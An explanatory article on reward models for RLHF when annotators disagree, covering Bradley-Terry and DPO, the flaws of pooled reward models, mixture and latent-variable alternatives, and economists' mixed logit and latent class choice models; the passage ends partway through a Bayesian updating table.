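# Latent-variable and mixture reward models for annotators who disagree

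## How a reward model is learned from many people's comparisons

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score for how good the response is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), chatbot developers fit a reward model to human judgments and then adjust a language model so that its responses score higher. The usual version assumes that everyone who supplies judgments shares one scale of values, apart from noise, but often they don't. For example, if one person reliably wants long answers and another reliably wants short ones, more careful labelling will not make them agree. Latent-variable and mixture reward models drop the assumption of a shared scale. They treat each person's preferences as depending on something hidden, which the modeller infers from that person's choices.

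RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training that follows a language model's pretraining into fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. RLHF dominates the preference stage, which Lambert describes as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Reasonable people are also most likely to disagree about what they want at this stage.

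### What preference data look like

A typical record holds a prompt, two responses and a choice between them. Lambert gives two answers to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One is a single sentence of advice, and the other is a page with headings, numbered steps and a closing rule of thumb. An annotator, who may be a real or simulated person, reads both and picks the one they prefer. Some datasets also store an identifier for the annotator.

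The best-known early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose approach later models followed. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. Any two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, which the team considered quite high, but an agreement rate alone cannot show whether the remaining disagreements come from carelessness or taste. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values in general.

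Datasets differ a good deal in what they record about annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares three: HH, Anthropic's collection of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness; PRISM, built from conversations with people born in 75 countries (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*); and the paper's own dataset, Community Alignment.

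| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Labels separable by annotator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

PRISM links each rating to a pseudonymous identifier and a detailed profile of the participant. Participants scored responses on a slider, and a researcher can convert these scores into comparisons but cannot reverse the conversion.

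The choice of responses matters as much as the choice of people. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the language model that generates the candidates hardly ever produces the religious reply, the dataset will contain no comparison on which the two groups could differ, and no statistical method can recover their disagreement.

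### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. Its origins lie in ranking competitors: as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount, Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. Each competitor has a positive strength, and the chance that one beats another is its share of their combined strength. Taking the logarithm of strength as the reward r, and writing x for the prompt and A and B for the responses, this becomes

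P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Conversely, if annotators choose A at a rate p, the formula gives a reward gap of ln(p / (1 − p)), the log odds.

Fitting means finding the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. Over a dataset of comparisons, the log-likelihood is

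Σ ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

and training pushes this sum up. In practice r is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number after the end of the response. Lambert's code for the loss takes one line, and the common practice is a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. When one pair of responses has many votes and the reward function is free to take any value on them, the best fit simply reproduces the vote: if 74% chose A, the fitted gap is the log odds of 0.74.

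Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula. Rewards of 3 and 1 predict the same choices as rewards of 103 and 101, and adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues chose the constant to add to their reward model so that the responses their labelers had written received an average reward of zero. This choice is only a convention when there is one reward function, but it causes problems when there are several. Adding 100 to one group's rewards doesn't change that group's predicted choices, but it would dominate any comparison of how well off two groups are.

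A reward gap of 2.2 between A and B means that the annotator picks A nine times out of ten. The gap also measures how much the annotator cares only if stronger preferences produce more consistent choices, which the model assumes.

### From rewards to a policy

The second half of the pipeline changes the language model itself. Researchers call it the policy, written π(y | x), the probability of giving response y to prompt x. One could train it simply to maximise reward, but a reward model is only reliable on text similar to what the annotators saw, and a policy free to wander will find strange responses with high scores. So the standard objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

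maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as they part. The number β sets the price of moving. (Some authors put the inverse there; in the survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a larger β means a weaker penalty.)

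This objective has an exact solution:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy takes the old probabilities and tilts them toward high reward. If A's reward exceeds B's by 1.05, then with β at 1 the odds of giving A over B go up by a factor of about 2.8. With β at 0.1 the factor is about 35,000. Halpern and colleagues make the same point in general terms: errors that look minor in the reward model can become large ones in the policy.

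Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response, which is why the early systems approached the solution by reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it. Solve the equation above for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln(π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β ln Z(x).

The awkward last term depends only on the prompt, and terms that depend only on the prompt drop out of the Bradley-Terry model. Substituting into the log-likelihood leaves a loss with no separate reward model in it. For each comparison, direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises

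−ln σ( β ln[π(chosen | x) / π₀(chosen | x)] − β ln[π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x)] ).

DPO training raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, giving most weight to the pairs that the current policy orders wrongly. According to Lambert, DPO took some months to catch on, until developers found that it needed a lower learning rate, and it then became a standard method for openly published models. DPO is simpler than RLHF, but *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) points out that both assume a single reward function captures the interests of the entire population.

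### Hidden differences between annotators

A pooled reward model is one reward function fitted to all annotators' comparisons together. Halpern and colleagues describe its underlying assumption that annotators are interchangeable and that conflicting choices are noisy readings of a common truth. This assumption leaves out hidden context, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define in *Distributional Preference Learning* as anything that affects the choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, what instructions they had or what day it was.

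A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that the modeller infers from its effects, here an annotator's kind of preferences inferred from their choices. It may be continuous, such as a degree of fondness for long answers, or it may take a few separate values. In the latter case each value is a type (or component), a preference pattern with its own reward function and its own share of the population. A mixture model puts the types together. If type k has share wₖ and reward function rₖ, then the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers A is

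P(A preferred to B | x) = Σₖ wₖ σ(rₖ(x, A) − rₖ(x, B)).

In the simplest version the shares are fixed; in others they vary with the prompt.

Take the two answers about sleep, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that the annotators come in two types. Eighty per cent of them choose the long answer with probability 0.9. The other 20% choose it with probability 0.1. The pooled rate is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

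and a pooled Bradley-Terry model therefore fits a reward gap of ln(0.74 / 0.26), or about 1.05, in favour of the long answer. The true gaps are +2.2 for the majority and −2.2 for the minority. The fitted gap describes nobody. It understates how firmly most people want the long answer and gets the direction wrong for everyone else.

The learned gap is also not the average of the true gaps. That average is 0.8 × 2.2 − 0.2 × 2.2, or about 1.32, which predicts a choice rate of 79%, not 74%. The logistic curve flattens toward its ends, so averaging people's choice probabilities gives a different result from averaging their rewards and then applying the curve. With only two responses, a pooled model can still match the overall choice rate. With more than two, it may not be able to, because Shirali and colleagues prove that no single Bradley-Terry model can in general represent a mixture of them.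 Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled training instead ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count.

Always guessing "long" predicts an annotator's choice correctly 74% of the time, and knowing each annotator's type raises that to 90%.

Anonymous comparisons, which do not record which labels came from the same person, are not enough to learn the annotator types. They show only the 74%, which a population of identical, rather indecisive annotators would also produce. Identifiers make it possible to compare one person's choices with each other. If one annotator of either type answers the same question twice, with fresh noise each time, the two choices differ 18% of the time. If two annotators picked at random answer it, their choices differ 38% of the time. With identical annotators, both figures would be 38%. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement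 Mean?*, show that the gap between these two rates measures exactly the part of the disagreement that comes from lasting differences between people.

### Rival accounts of the disagreement

Researchers interpret a figure like that 74% differently. Those who use a single reward function treat it as a shared preference for the long answer plus noise, or as a compromise that is good enough to train on. Those who fit discrete types attribute it to separate groups of people, each with its own reward function. Others doubt that such groups exist. They think taste for length varies by degrees, and they use a continuous latent variable to place each person along the range. Ideal-point models, which began in psychology and which political scientists later used to study legislators' votes, give each person a most preferred position on that range, such as an answer of 300 words. Reward falls with distance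 from that position in both directions, so the same reader can reject one answer as too short and another as too long.

In the last account, the data mix criteria instead of groups of people. The same annotator may judge by thoroughness on one occasion and by readability on the next. HH is a clear example, since its annotators judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and merging the two parts hides which was which. If annotators picked their criterion afresh each time, the sleep example would still give 74%, but an annotator who judged the same pair twice would disagree with themselves as often as with another annotator.

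The accounts disagree on whether comparisons can reveal hidden types at all, given how few most annotators supply, and on how many types to look for if they can. They also disagree on whether the types an algorithm finds correspond to anything outside the data, such as age, country or moral outlook, or are just convenient ways to divide the choices. It is also unclear in advance how much prediction will improve for real people, whose differences may be much smaller than +2.2 against −2.2. A developer who finds an 80/20 split but can release only one policy still has to decide what the 20% should get.

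## The case for one pooled reward model, and what it gets wrong

A pooled reward model doesn't need annotator identifiers, so a developer can train one on anonymous comparisons such as those in HH. It also fits a single reward function to all the data, whereas a developer who splits the annotators into five types fits each function to roughly a fifth of the data and may put some people in the wrong type. If the developer releases only one policy, all the groups have to share it, however many reward models were trained. Shirali and colleagues, who criticise pooled training at length, allow that a single policy makes sense when the developer can't observe a user's type, or when a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

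Some theoretical results also support pooling. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled training ranks responses by their average reward if people's deviations from that average are independent and identically distributed across responses. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, cite a related result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF follows the majority ranking, whenever a consistent one exists, if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

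The argument from the single policy is probably the weakest of these. Chatbots with user accounts have custom instructions, settings and a memory of past conversations. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that one policy can use that context to give different people different answers.

### What pooled training learns

A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another response drawn at random from those under comparison. To see why pooled training ranks by it, set the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to r(a) to zero. For every response a, this gives

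average over b of P(a preferred to b) = average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)).

The left side is the Borda count. The right side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a higher Borda count always means a higher fitted reward. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO, where responses with higher Borda counts have a higher ratio of trained-policy probability to reference-policy probability.

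Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the trouble with an assistant for college applicants. Should it mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students? Suppose (these numbers are invented) that 80% of users find the information a minor nuisance, with a reward gap of −1, while the other 20% badly need it, with a gap of +6. The average gap favours mentioning the grant:

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 6 = +0.4.

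The rate at which users choose the answer that mentions it is

0.8 × σ(−1) + 0.2 × σ(6) ≈ 0.41,

so the pooled model fits a gap of about −0.34 and the assistant learns to leave the grant out. Raising the minority's gap from 6 to 600 would change almost nothing, because nobody can choose an answer more than 100% of the time. That is not always a defect. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

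With three or more responses, the Borda count ranking also depends on which responses the developer happened to sample. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average. If response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two split the rest equally, pooled training also ranks response 2 first. If response 3 makes up 4%, pooled training ranks response 1 first, even though the annotators' preferences are the same. This happens even with unlimited data. Responses 1 and 2 are almost tied against each other, but response 1 beats response 3 about 57% of the time and response 2 beats it only 52% of the time, so a slightly larger share of comparisons against response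 3 is enough to put response 1 first.

Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using the respondents' political leanings as types. Changing how often each option came up for comparison could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions, about one in five, and the top choice in 136. They also relabelled HH using three artificial types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A pooled reward model still matched the ranking by average reward in 89.6% of test comparisons. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%, a modest gain given that the types were built to conflict.

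A different loss function would not solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues extend this result to any continuous model of choice, including Bradley-Terry. A pooled method that recovers the average must therefore assume something about how people differ.

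### An impossibility theorem and its gaps

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, try to turn the complaint about minorities into a theorem. They take rewards to be linear, so that a parameter vector φ multiplies a vector of features of the prompt and response, whose length is at most D. Group u has its own parameters φᵤ and population share wᵤ, and the pooled model has parameters φ\*. Their Lemma 1 is

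‖φ\* − φᵤ‖ ≥ ε(1 − wᵤ) / (4D).

ε measures how distinctive group u is. It is the distance between the choice probabilities of u and those of some other group j, minus the largest distance between j and any group except u. With only two groups, ε is the difference between their choice probabilities, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the sleep example. The idea is sound in that case, because the pooled choice rate lies a fraction 1 − wᵤ of the way from group u to the other group, and the parameters have to move some distance to produce that change in probability.

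Theorem 1 carries the bound over to the policy. It concerns the group's regret, the reward it loses compared with the policy best for it, here with the KL penalty included. The theorem puts this at no less than

(λ / (64β²L)) · ε(1 − wᵤ) / D²,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix and L is a smoothness constant.

Neither proof quite works as written. The lemma's proof sets the pooled model's choice probabilities equal to the weighted average of the groups' probabilities, but a single Bradley-Terry model generally cannot match such a mixture. Dong and colleagues give a simple example that no reward function can fit, in which the pooled annotators prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, each by two to one. Each preference requires a reward gap of ln 2, so the gaps around the loop add up to 3 ln 2, when they must add up to zero. If the best-fitting model misses the true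 mixture by a distance δ, one can repair the lemma by subtracting δ from ε(1 − wᵤ) and keeping the rest of the argument, although a large δ may make the bound trivial.

The proof of Theorem 1 contains an algebra error. The appendix derives a bound that contains the squared distance ‖φ\* − φᵤ‖² and then substitutes Lemma 1. Squaring the lemma gives ε²(1 − wᵤ)² / (16D²), but the next line squares only the denominator, giving ε(1 − wᵤ) / (16D²). Since ε and 1 − wᵤ are at most 1, the printed bound is too strong. In the sleep example, the minority's term should be 0.41 instead of 0.64. For a 20% minority whose choice probabilities differ from the majority's by ten percentage points, it should be 0.0064 instead of 0.08. The proof also drops the term ln Z(x) when it converts policies into rewards, so it treats two reward functions that differ by a constant as leading to different policies.

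The qualitative conclusion still holds and can be shown with a shorter argument. The exact solution for the best policy implies that a group's regret under any policy π is β · KL(π ‖ πᵤ), where πᵤ is the group's own best policy. The regret is positive whenever the two policies differ. In the sleep example, with β at 1 and a reference policy that gives each answer half the time, the minority's regret under the pooled policy is 1.16 and the majority's is 0.10. But under a policy trained on the true average reward, the minority's regret would be even higher, at 1.32. The minority loses because it shares a policy with a larger group, and separate reward models would not by themselves change that. Chakraborty and colleagues make the same point, so after fitting one reward model per group, they train the policy for whichever group is worst off.

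Their experiment shows more directly what happens to the reward model. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators. One chose responses that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other chose responses only a PhD student in the field could follow. They trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the two.

| Majority to minority | Minority's choices predicted | Majority's choices predicted | Both, weighted by group size |
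|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 48.8% | 72.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 45.2% | 72.4% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 42.0% | 71.6% | 68.9% |

Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority happens by 2:1, when the model already predicts their choices slightly worse than a coin toss would. Chakraborty and colleagues also report a plain average of the two groups, which falls to 57% at 10:1 but counts a minority of one in eleven as half the population. Weighted by the actual ratio, as in the last column, accuracy at 10:1 is about 69%, the same as at 1:1, so a developer who tracked only accuracy on data like the training data would see nothing wrong.

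*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves a later result of the same kind as Lemma 1 in Chakraborty and colleagues. On a mixed population, the prediction loss of any single Bradley-Terry model has a lower bound that rises with the variance between the groups' choice probabilities. Making the reward function more flexible cannot lower this bound.

### How much welfare can pooling lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask whether alignment methods serve even the average user well, leaving minorities aside. They use a measure from voting theory called distortion. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means that average utility may be only a quarter of the best achievable.

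Utilities run from 0 to 1 for each person, which settles how to compare people. A person prefers A to B with probability σ(s · (u(A) − u(B))), where s measures how consistently people follow their utilities. (Gölz and colleagues write β for this, but it is unrelated to the KL price.) Their main results, for large s and unlimited data, are these:

| | Policy free to move | Policy held near the reference |
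|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model (RLHF or DPO) | At least about s, at most of order s² | At least exponential in s, and sometimes unlimited |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About s/2 | About s/2 |

The limit in the last row comes from the data. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, a small minority gets utility 1 from response a and nothing from any other, while a large majority gets a tiny utility from every response except a. The group sizes make every response beat every other exactly half the time. The comparisons then look like coin tosses, so no method can tell that a has a far higher average utility. At s = 5, where someone picks their favourite over their least favourite 99.3% of the time, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the achievable welfare. Gölz and colleagues prove a guarantee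 of about 16% for a pooled reward model with no KL limit.

The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the comparisons and the policy. Suppose most comparisons are between a or b and a third response c, which the reference policy almost never gives. The reward model fits the many comparisons with c at the expense of the few between a and b. But the policy has to stay near the reference, so it can really only choose between a and b, and it can choose badly. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF does this badly when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself, which is closer to how developers often collect them.

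Nash learning, which is also a pooled method, matches the best possible guarantee. Without a reward model, it uses pooled win rates to look for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. So these results count against fitting a single reward function more than against pooling people's choices. They are also worst cases, and a typical population may lose much less. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* notes that the Nash guarantee covers the whole population but not its subgroups, and asks whether a policy that sees user context could meet it for many overlapping groups at once. The developer would have to specify those groups in advance.

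### Correcting the average without finding the types

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) offers a repair that changes only the loss, keeping the anonymous data and the single reward function. Standard training fits the reward model to the rate at which people choose each response. The sign estimator fits it only to predict which response people prefer, by maximising the share of comparisons in which the chosen response has the higher reward.

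This works if people's deviations from the average are symmetric. Suppose the average reward gap on some pair is m, and for everyone whose gap is m + e there is someone whose gap is m − e. The mean of σ(m + e) and σ(m − e) is above one half exactly when m is positive, so the majority always favors the option with the higher average reward, however much people differ. The size of the majority is less trustworthy, because disagreement moves choice rates toward one half by different amounts on different pairs. Standard training fits these distorted rates and so learns the wrong trade-offs between features.

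Counting correct directions gives a loss made of flat steps, which gradient descent can't use. The sign estimator replaces the steps with a steep S-curve and makes it steeper as training goes on. A smoother, convex substitute would be easier to optimise, but the obvious one is the logistic loss, which standard training already uses. In theory, learning is slow because the guaranteed error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves every direction unchanged, so the method recovers the order of responses by average reward but not the scale of the rewards.

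*The Sign Estimator* reports a test on 200 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini from real Americans' survey answers, using comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the learned reward vector and the true average fell from 63° under standard pooled training to 41° under the sign estimator. Disagreement with the average over which response was better fell from about 13% of pairs to under 8%. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method can tolerate some violation of it. The 13% figure also suggests, like the relabelled HH experiment, that standard pooled training matches the average's preference on nearly nine pairs in ten.

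The same test included a mixture model, fitted with the algorithm from MaxMin-RLHF. With two types, the mixture model beat standard pooling. It did worse with three or five types than with two, and the sign estimator beat every version. The test sampled users with replacement from the 200 simulated people and took only five comparisons per draw, so the algorithm had very little data for assigning each user to a type. The version of *The Sign Estimator* presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 adds tests on real human feedback, and again reports that the estimator predicts better than standard training and several methods that model groups explicitly.

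The sign estimator would not help the students who need the Pell Grant. Their deviations from the average are large and everyone else's are small, so the distribution is far from symmetric, and the estimator would follow the 59% of choices that leave the grant out.

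## Taste as a distribution: latent class and mixed logit models in economics

Economists faced the problem of mixed tastes long before chatbots existed. A transport agency planning a rail line needs to predict how many people will ride it, and an electricity company offering loans on efficient refrigerators needs to predict how many households will take one. Neither needs to know what any particular person wants, so economists estimate how tastes are distributed across the population and add up the choices that the distribution implies. The sign estimator recovers only the average taste, while a model of the whole distribution also accounts for people with unusual needs, such as the students who need the Pell Grant.

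### Random utility and the red bus

Random utility theory assumes that each person picks the option with the highest utility, but that the analyst observes only part of what makes up that utility. Write the utility of option i as Vᵢ + εᵢ, where Vᵢ is the part the analyst can model and εᵢ stands for everything else. If the ε terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability of choosing i is

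P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ).

Economists call this the logit model. With two options, it is the Bradley-Terry model with V as the reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) derives the usual reward model this way.

The logit model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds of choosing i over j are exp(Vᵢ − Vⱼ), whatever other options are available. Scheid, Wan and colleagues (2026) repeat the standard example in *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling*. A commuter takes the car half the time and a blue bus half the time. The bus company then adds a red bus, identical except for its colour. The car should keep roughly its half, with the two buses sharing the rest. But the logit model keeps the odds between car and blue bus equal, and gives the two identical buses equal odds, so each option gets a third and the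 buses' combined share rises from a half to two thirds. This flaw doesn't always matter. Scheid and colleagues also recall that a logit forecast of demand for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, was extremely accurate.

Allowing for differences in taste corrects much of the logit model's error. Suppose that half the commuters choose the car over the blue bus 90% of the time, and the other half choose the bus 90% of the time. Overall, the car gets 50% of trips. When the red bus arrives, the odds among car, blue bus and red bus are 9:1:1 for the first group, so they take the car for 82% of their trips. The odds for the second group are 1:9:9, so they take it for 5%. The car's overall share is about 44%, compared with the 33% that the logit model predicts without these differences. If each group's preference were 99 to 1, the car's share would be 49%. The buses compete mainly with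 each other because they appeal to the same people. Within each group, though, the odds between car and blue bus haven't changed.

Two paraphrases of the same chatbot answer raise the same problem as the red bus and the blue bus. A reward model that only compares two responses at a time doesn't run into this problem directly, but anyone who uses it to predict which of several responses people will pick will face it.

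### The mixed logit model

In applied work V is usually a weighted sum β · x, where x lists an option's attributes, such as price, and β says how much a person cares about each. The mixed logit model lets β vary between people with density g(β | θ), where θ describes the population, for instance by the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient. If someone faces T choices and picks options i₁ to i_T, the probability of that sequence is

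P(i₁, …, i_T | θ) = ∫ [ Πₜ Lₜ(iₜ | β) ] g(β | θ) dβ,

where Lₜ(iₜ | β) is the logit probability of choice t for a person with coefficients β.

The product is inside the integral because each person's β is the same across all their choices. The model can therefore use the consistency of one person's choices to separate lasting differences in taste from noise. Anonymous comparisons lack this information because they don't record which choices came from the same person.

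The integral rarely has a closed form, so economists approximate it by simulation. For a trial value of θ, they draw a few hundred values of β from g for each person, compute the product for each draw and average the results. They then sum the logarithms of these averages over everyone in the sample and adjust θ to maximize the sum. Using too few draws biases the result, because the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is biased.

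Revelt and Train, in *Incentives for Appliance Efficiency in a Competitive Energy Environment*, applied the method to refrigerators. In a survey, 401 customers of Southern California Edison made 6,081 choices between models that differed in price, running cost and any rebate or loan on offer. Revelt and Train gave everyone the same price coefficient and assumed that the others followed normal distributions. Some of their estimates are:

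| Attribute | Mean coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Price, per $100 | −1.23 | Same for everyone |
| Annual energy savings, per $100 | 3.03 | 2.24 |
| Interest rate on the loan | −48.5 | 44.4 |
| Comes with a rebate (beyond its cash value) | 0.02 | 1.30 |

Dividing a taste coefficient by the price coefficient gives willingness to pay in dollars. The average customer would pay about $2.46 more for a refrigerator that saves an extra dollar a year.

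The rebate row is the most relevant to pooled reward models. Its mean is almost exactly zero, but its standard deviation implies that about half the customers like rebates and half dislike them, many of them strongly. An analyst who looked only at the mean would conclude that nobody cares whether a price cut takes the form of a rebate. Revelt and Train suggest that some people take a rebate as proof that the company believes its own claims about savings, while others take it as a sign that the appliance can't sell on its merits.

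The assumption that tastes are normally distributed implies that about 9% of customers would prefer a refrigerator that saves less energy, which could reflect real mistrust of the company's claims. It also implies that 14% would prefer to pay a higher interest rate, which is harder to believe.

Survey answers also exaggerated people's preference for efficient refrigerators, so Revelt and Train adjusted their model to match customers' actual purchases. They then used it to forecast the response to loans that the company had never offered. The predicted share of buyers choosing a standard refrigerator was 54.6% with no programme, 46.1% under the existing rebates and 32.0% with zero-interest loans. The forecast probably overstates the effect of the loans, because it assumes that buyers can't get credit elsewhere for a standard refrigerator.

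### How general is the model?

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes, under mild conditions. Utility must be a bounded, continuous function of the observed and unobserved variables. The attributes and personal characteristics must have bounded ranges, the number of options must have an upper limit, and ties must have probability zero. Then, for any tolerance η, there are functions x of the observed variables and a distribution of coefficients for which the mixed logit's choice probabilities never differ from the random utility model's by more than η.

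The proof replaces the true utility with a polynomial that is close to it everywhere. The unobserved variables go into the random coefficients and the observed ones into x. Adding Gumbel noise then turns the model into a mixture of logits, and if the noise is small enough, it rarely changes which option has the highest utility.

The theorem shows that a good approximation exists, but McFadden and Train point out that it gives no practical guidance on which distribution to use or how many terms to include, and that the data may not determine the parameters. However, they cite simulation studies in which fairly simple mixtures, such as a few latent classes, captured quite complex patterns of taste.

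Most applied models are also narrower than the one in the theorem, which allows x to contain polynomials. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) explains that economists prefer the plain linear version because the general one is too flexible to estimate easily. According to *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2022), the linear version can approximate every random utility model only if the number of attributes is, in general, at least the number of options minus one.

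A mixed logit model with utility linear in answer length cannot represent a majority preference for medium-length answers. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer are evenly spaced in length, and each person's utility is b times length. People favor the long answer if b is positive and the short one if b is negative. The probability of choosing the medium answer is 1 / (1 + eᵇ + e⁻ᵇ), which is never more than a third, so no distribution of b can reproduce the choices of a group in which most people like the medium answer best. Adding squared length as a second attribute solves the problem.

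Scheid and colleagues show that choices from a limited number of menus are generally compatible with many taste distributions, and that these can give different predictions for a new menu. A model that fits past choices perfectly can therefore still forecast badly, so they compute the whole range of predictions consistent with the data.

### Latent classes

If the distribution g puts all its weight on a finite number of points, the integral becomes a sum. This gives the latent class logit, which is the same model as the mixture of types in the sleep example. *A Probabilistic Choice Model for Market Segmentation and Elasticity Structure* (Kamakura and Russell, 1989) used segments that differ in brand preference and price sensitivity to study competition between national brands and private labels.

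Greene and Hensher (2002), in *A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis*, let the chance of belonging to each class depend on a person's observed characteristics z:

H_q(z) = exp(θ_q · z) / Σₛ exp(θₛ · z),

P(i₁, …, i_T | z) = Σ_q H_q(z) Πₜ Pₜ(iₜ | class q).

If z were an annotator's age, older annotators could be more likely to belong to the class that likes long answers, but age would not determine any annotator's class. Without such information, the class shares are constants.

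Greene and Hensher fitted mixed logit and latent class models to the choices of 274 New Zealand drivers, who each chose 16 times among three kinds of road. The log-likelihood was −4,095 for the plain logit, −3,595 for a mixed logit and −3,533 for a model with three latent classes (they tried two to five). Letting tastes vary thus improved the fit a great deal, but the two richer models gave different estimates of those tastes. In the mixed logit, the average driver would pay NZ$7.36 to save an hour on a two-lane road. In the latent class model, classes of 32%, 27% and 41% of drivers would pay NZ$3.39, NZ$7.33 and NZ$1.26, which averages about NZ$3.60. If travel time on the two-lane road rose by half, the road's share of trips would fall by 9.3 percentage points according to the mixed logit and by 3.0 according to the latent class model.

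Greene and Hensher call the comparison inconclusive. It was also uneven, because their mixed logit had seven free parameters and let only the travel-time coefficients vary, with a spread tied to the mean, while their latent class model had 23 and let every coefficient vary. It is safer to conclude that two models can both fit far better than one that assumes a single taste and still lead to very different advice for a planner.

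Latent class models sort people into a few types of taste, but few economists take these types literally. Kim, Menzefricke and Feinberg (2004) write that real distributions are surely not discrete, and object that latent classes miss the variation inside each class. A normal distribution captures continuous variation, but it has only one peak and so can't represent two separate camps. Choice data may not be enough to tell whether taste is discrete or continuous. Li, Zhang and Bing (2026), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions*, draw on an older result that when the analyst doesn't restrict the shape of the distribution, a best-fitting one can be a finite set of points. The best fit may therefore look like a handful of types even if taste varies smoothly, so finding types doesn't show that the population contains groups.

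People may also differ in how they choose, not just in what they like. *Modeling Preference and Structural Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice* shows through simulations that ignoring either difference can lead analysts to misread the segments a model finds.

### From the population to one person

Once the population distribution is known, a person's own choices show where in it they are likely to be. By Bayes' rule,

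h(β | choices) = P(choices | β) · g(β | θ) / P(choices | θ).

In the sleep example, 80% of annotators choose long answers with probability 0.9, and the other 20% choose them with probability 0.1. Suppose a new annotator chooses between a long and a short answer to each of several questions.

| Choices so far | Probability of the type that likes short answers | Probability of choosing short next |
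|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 26% |
| Short | 69% | 65% |
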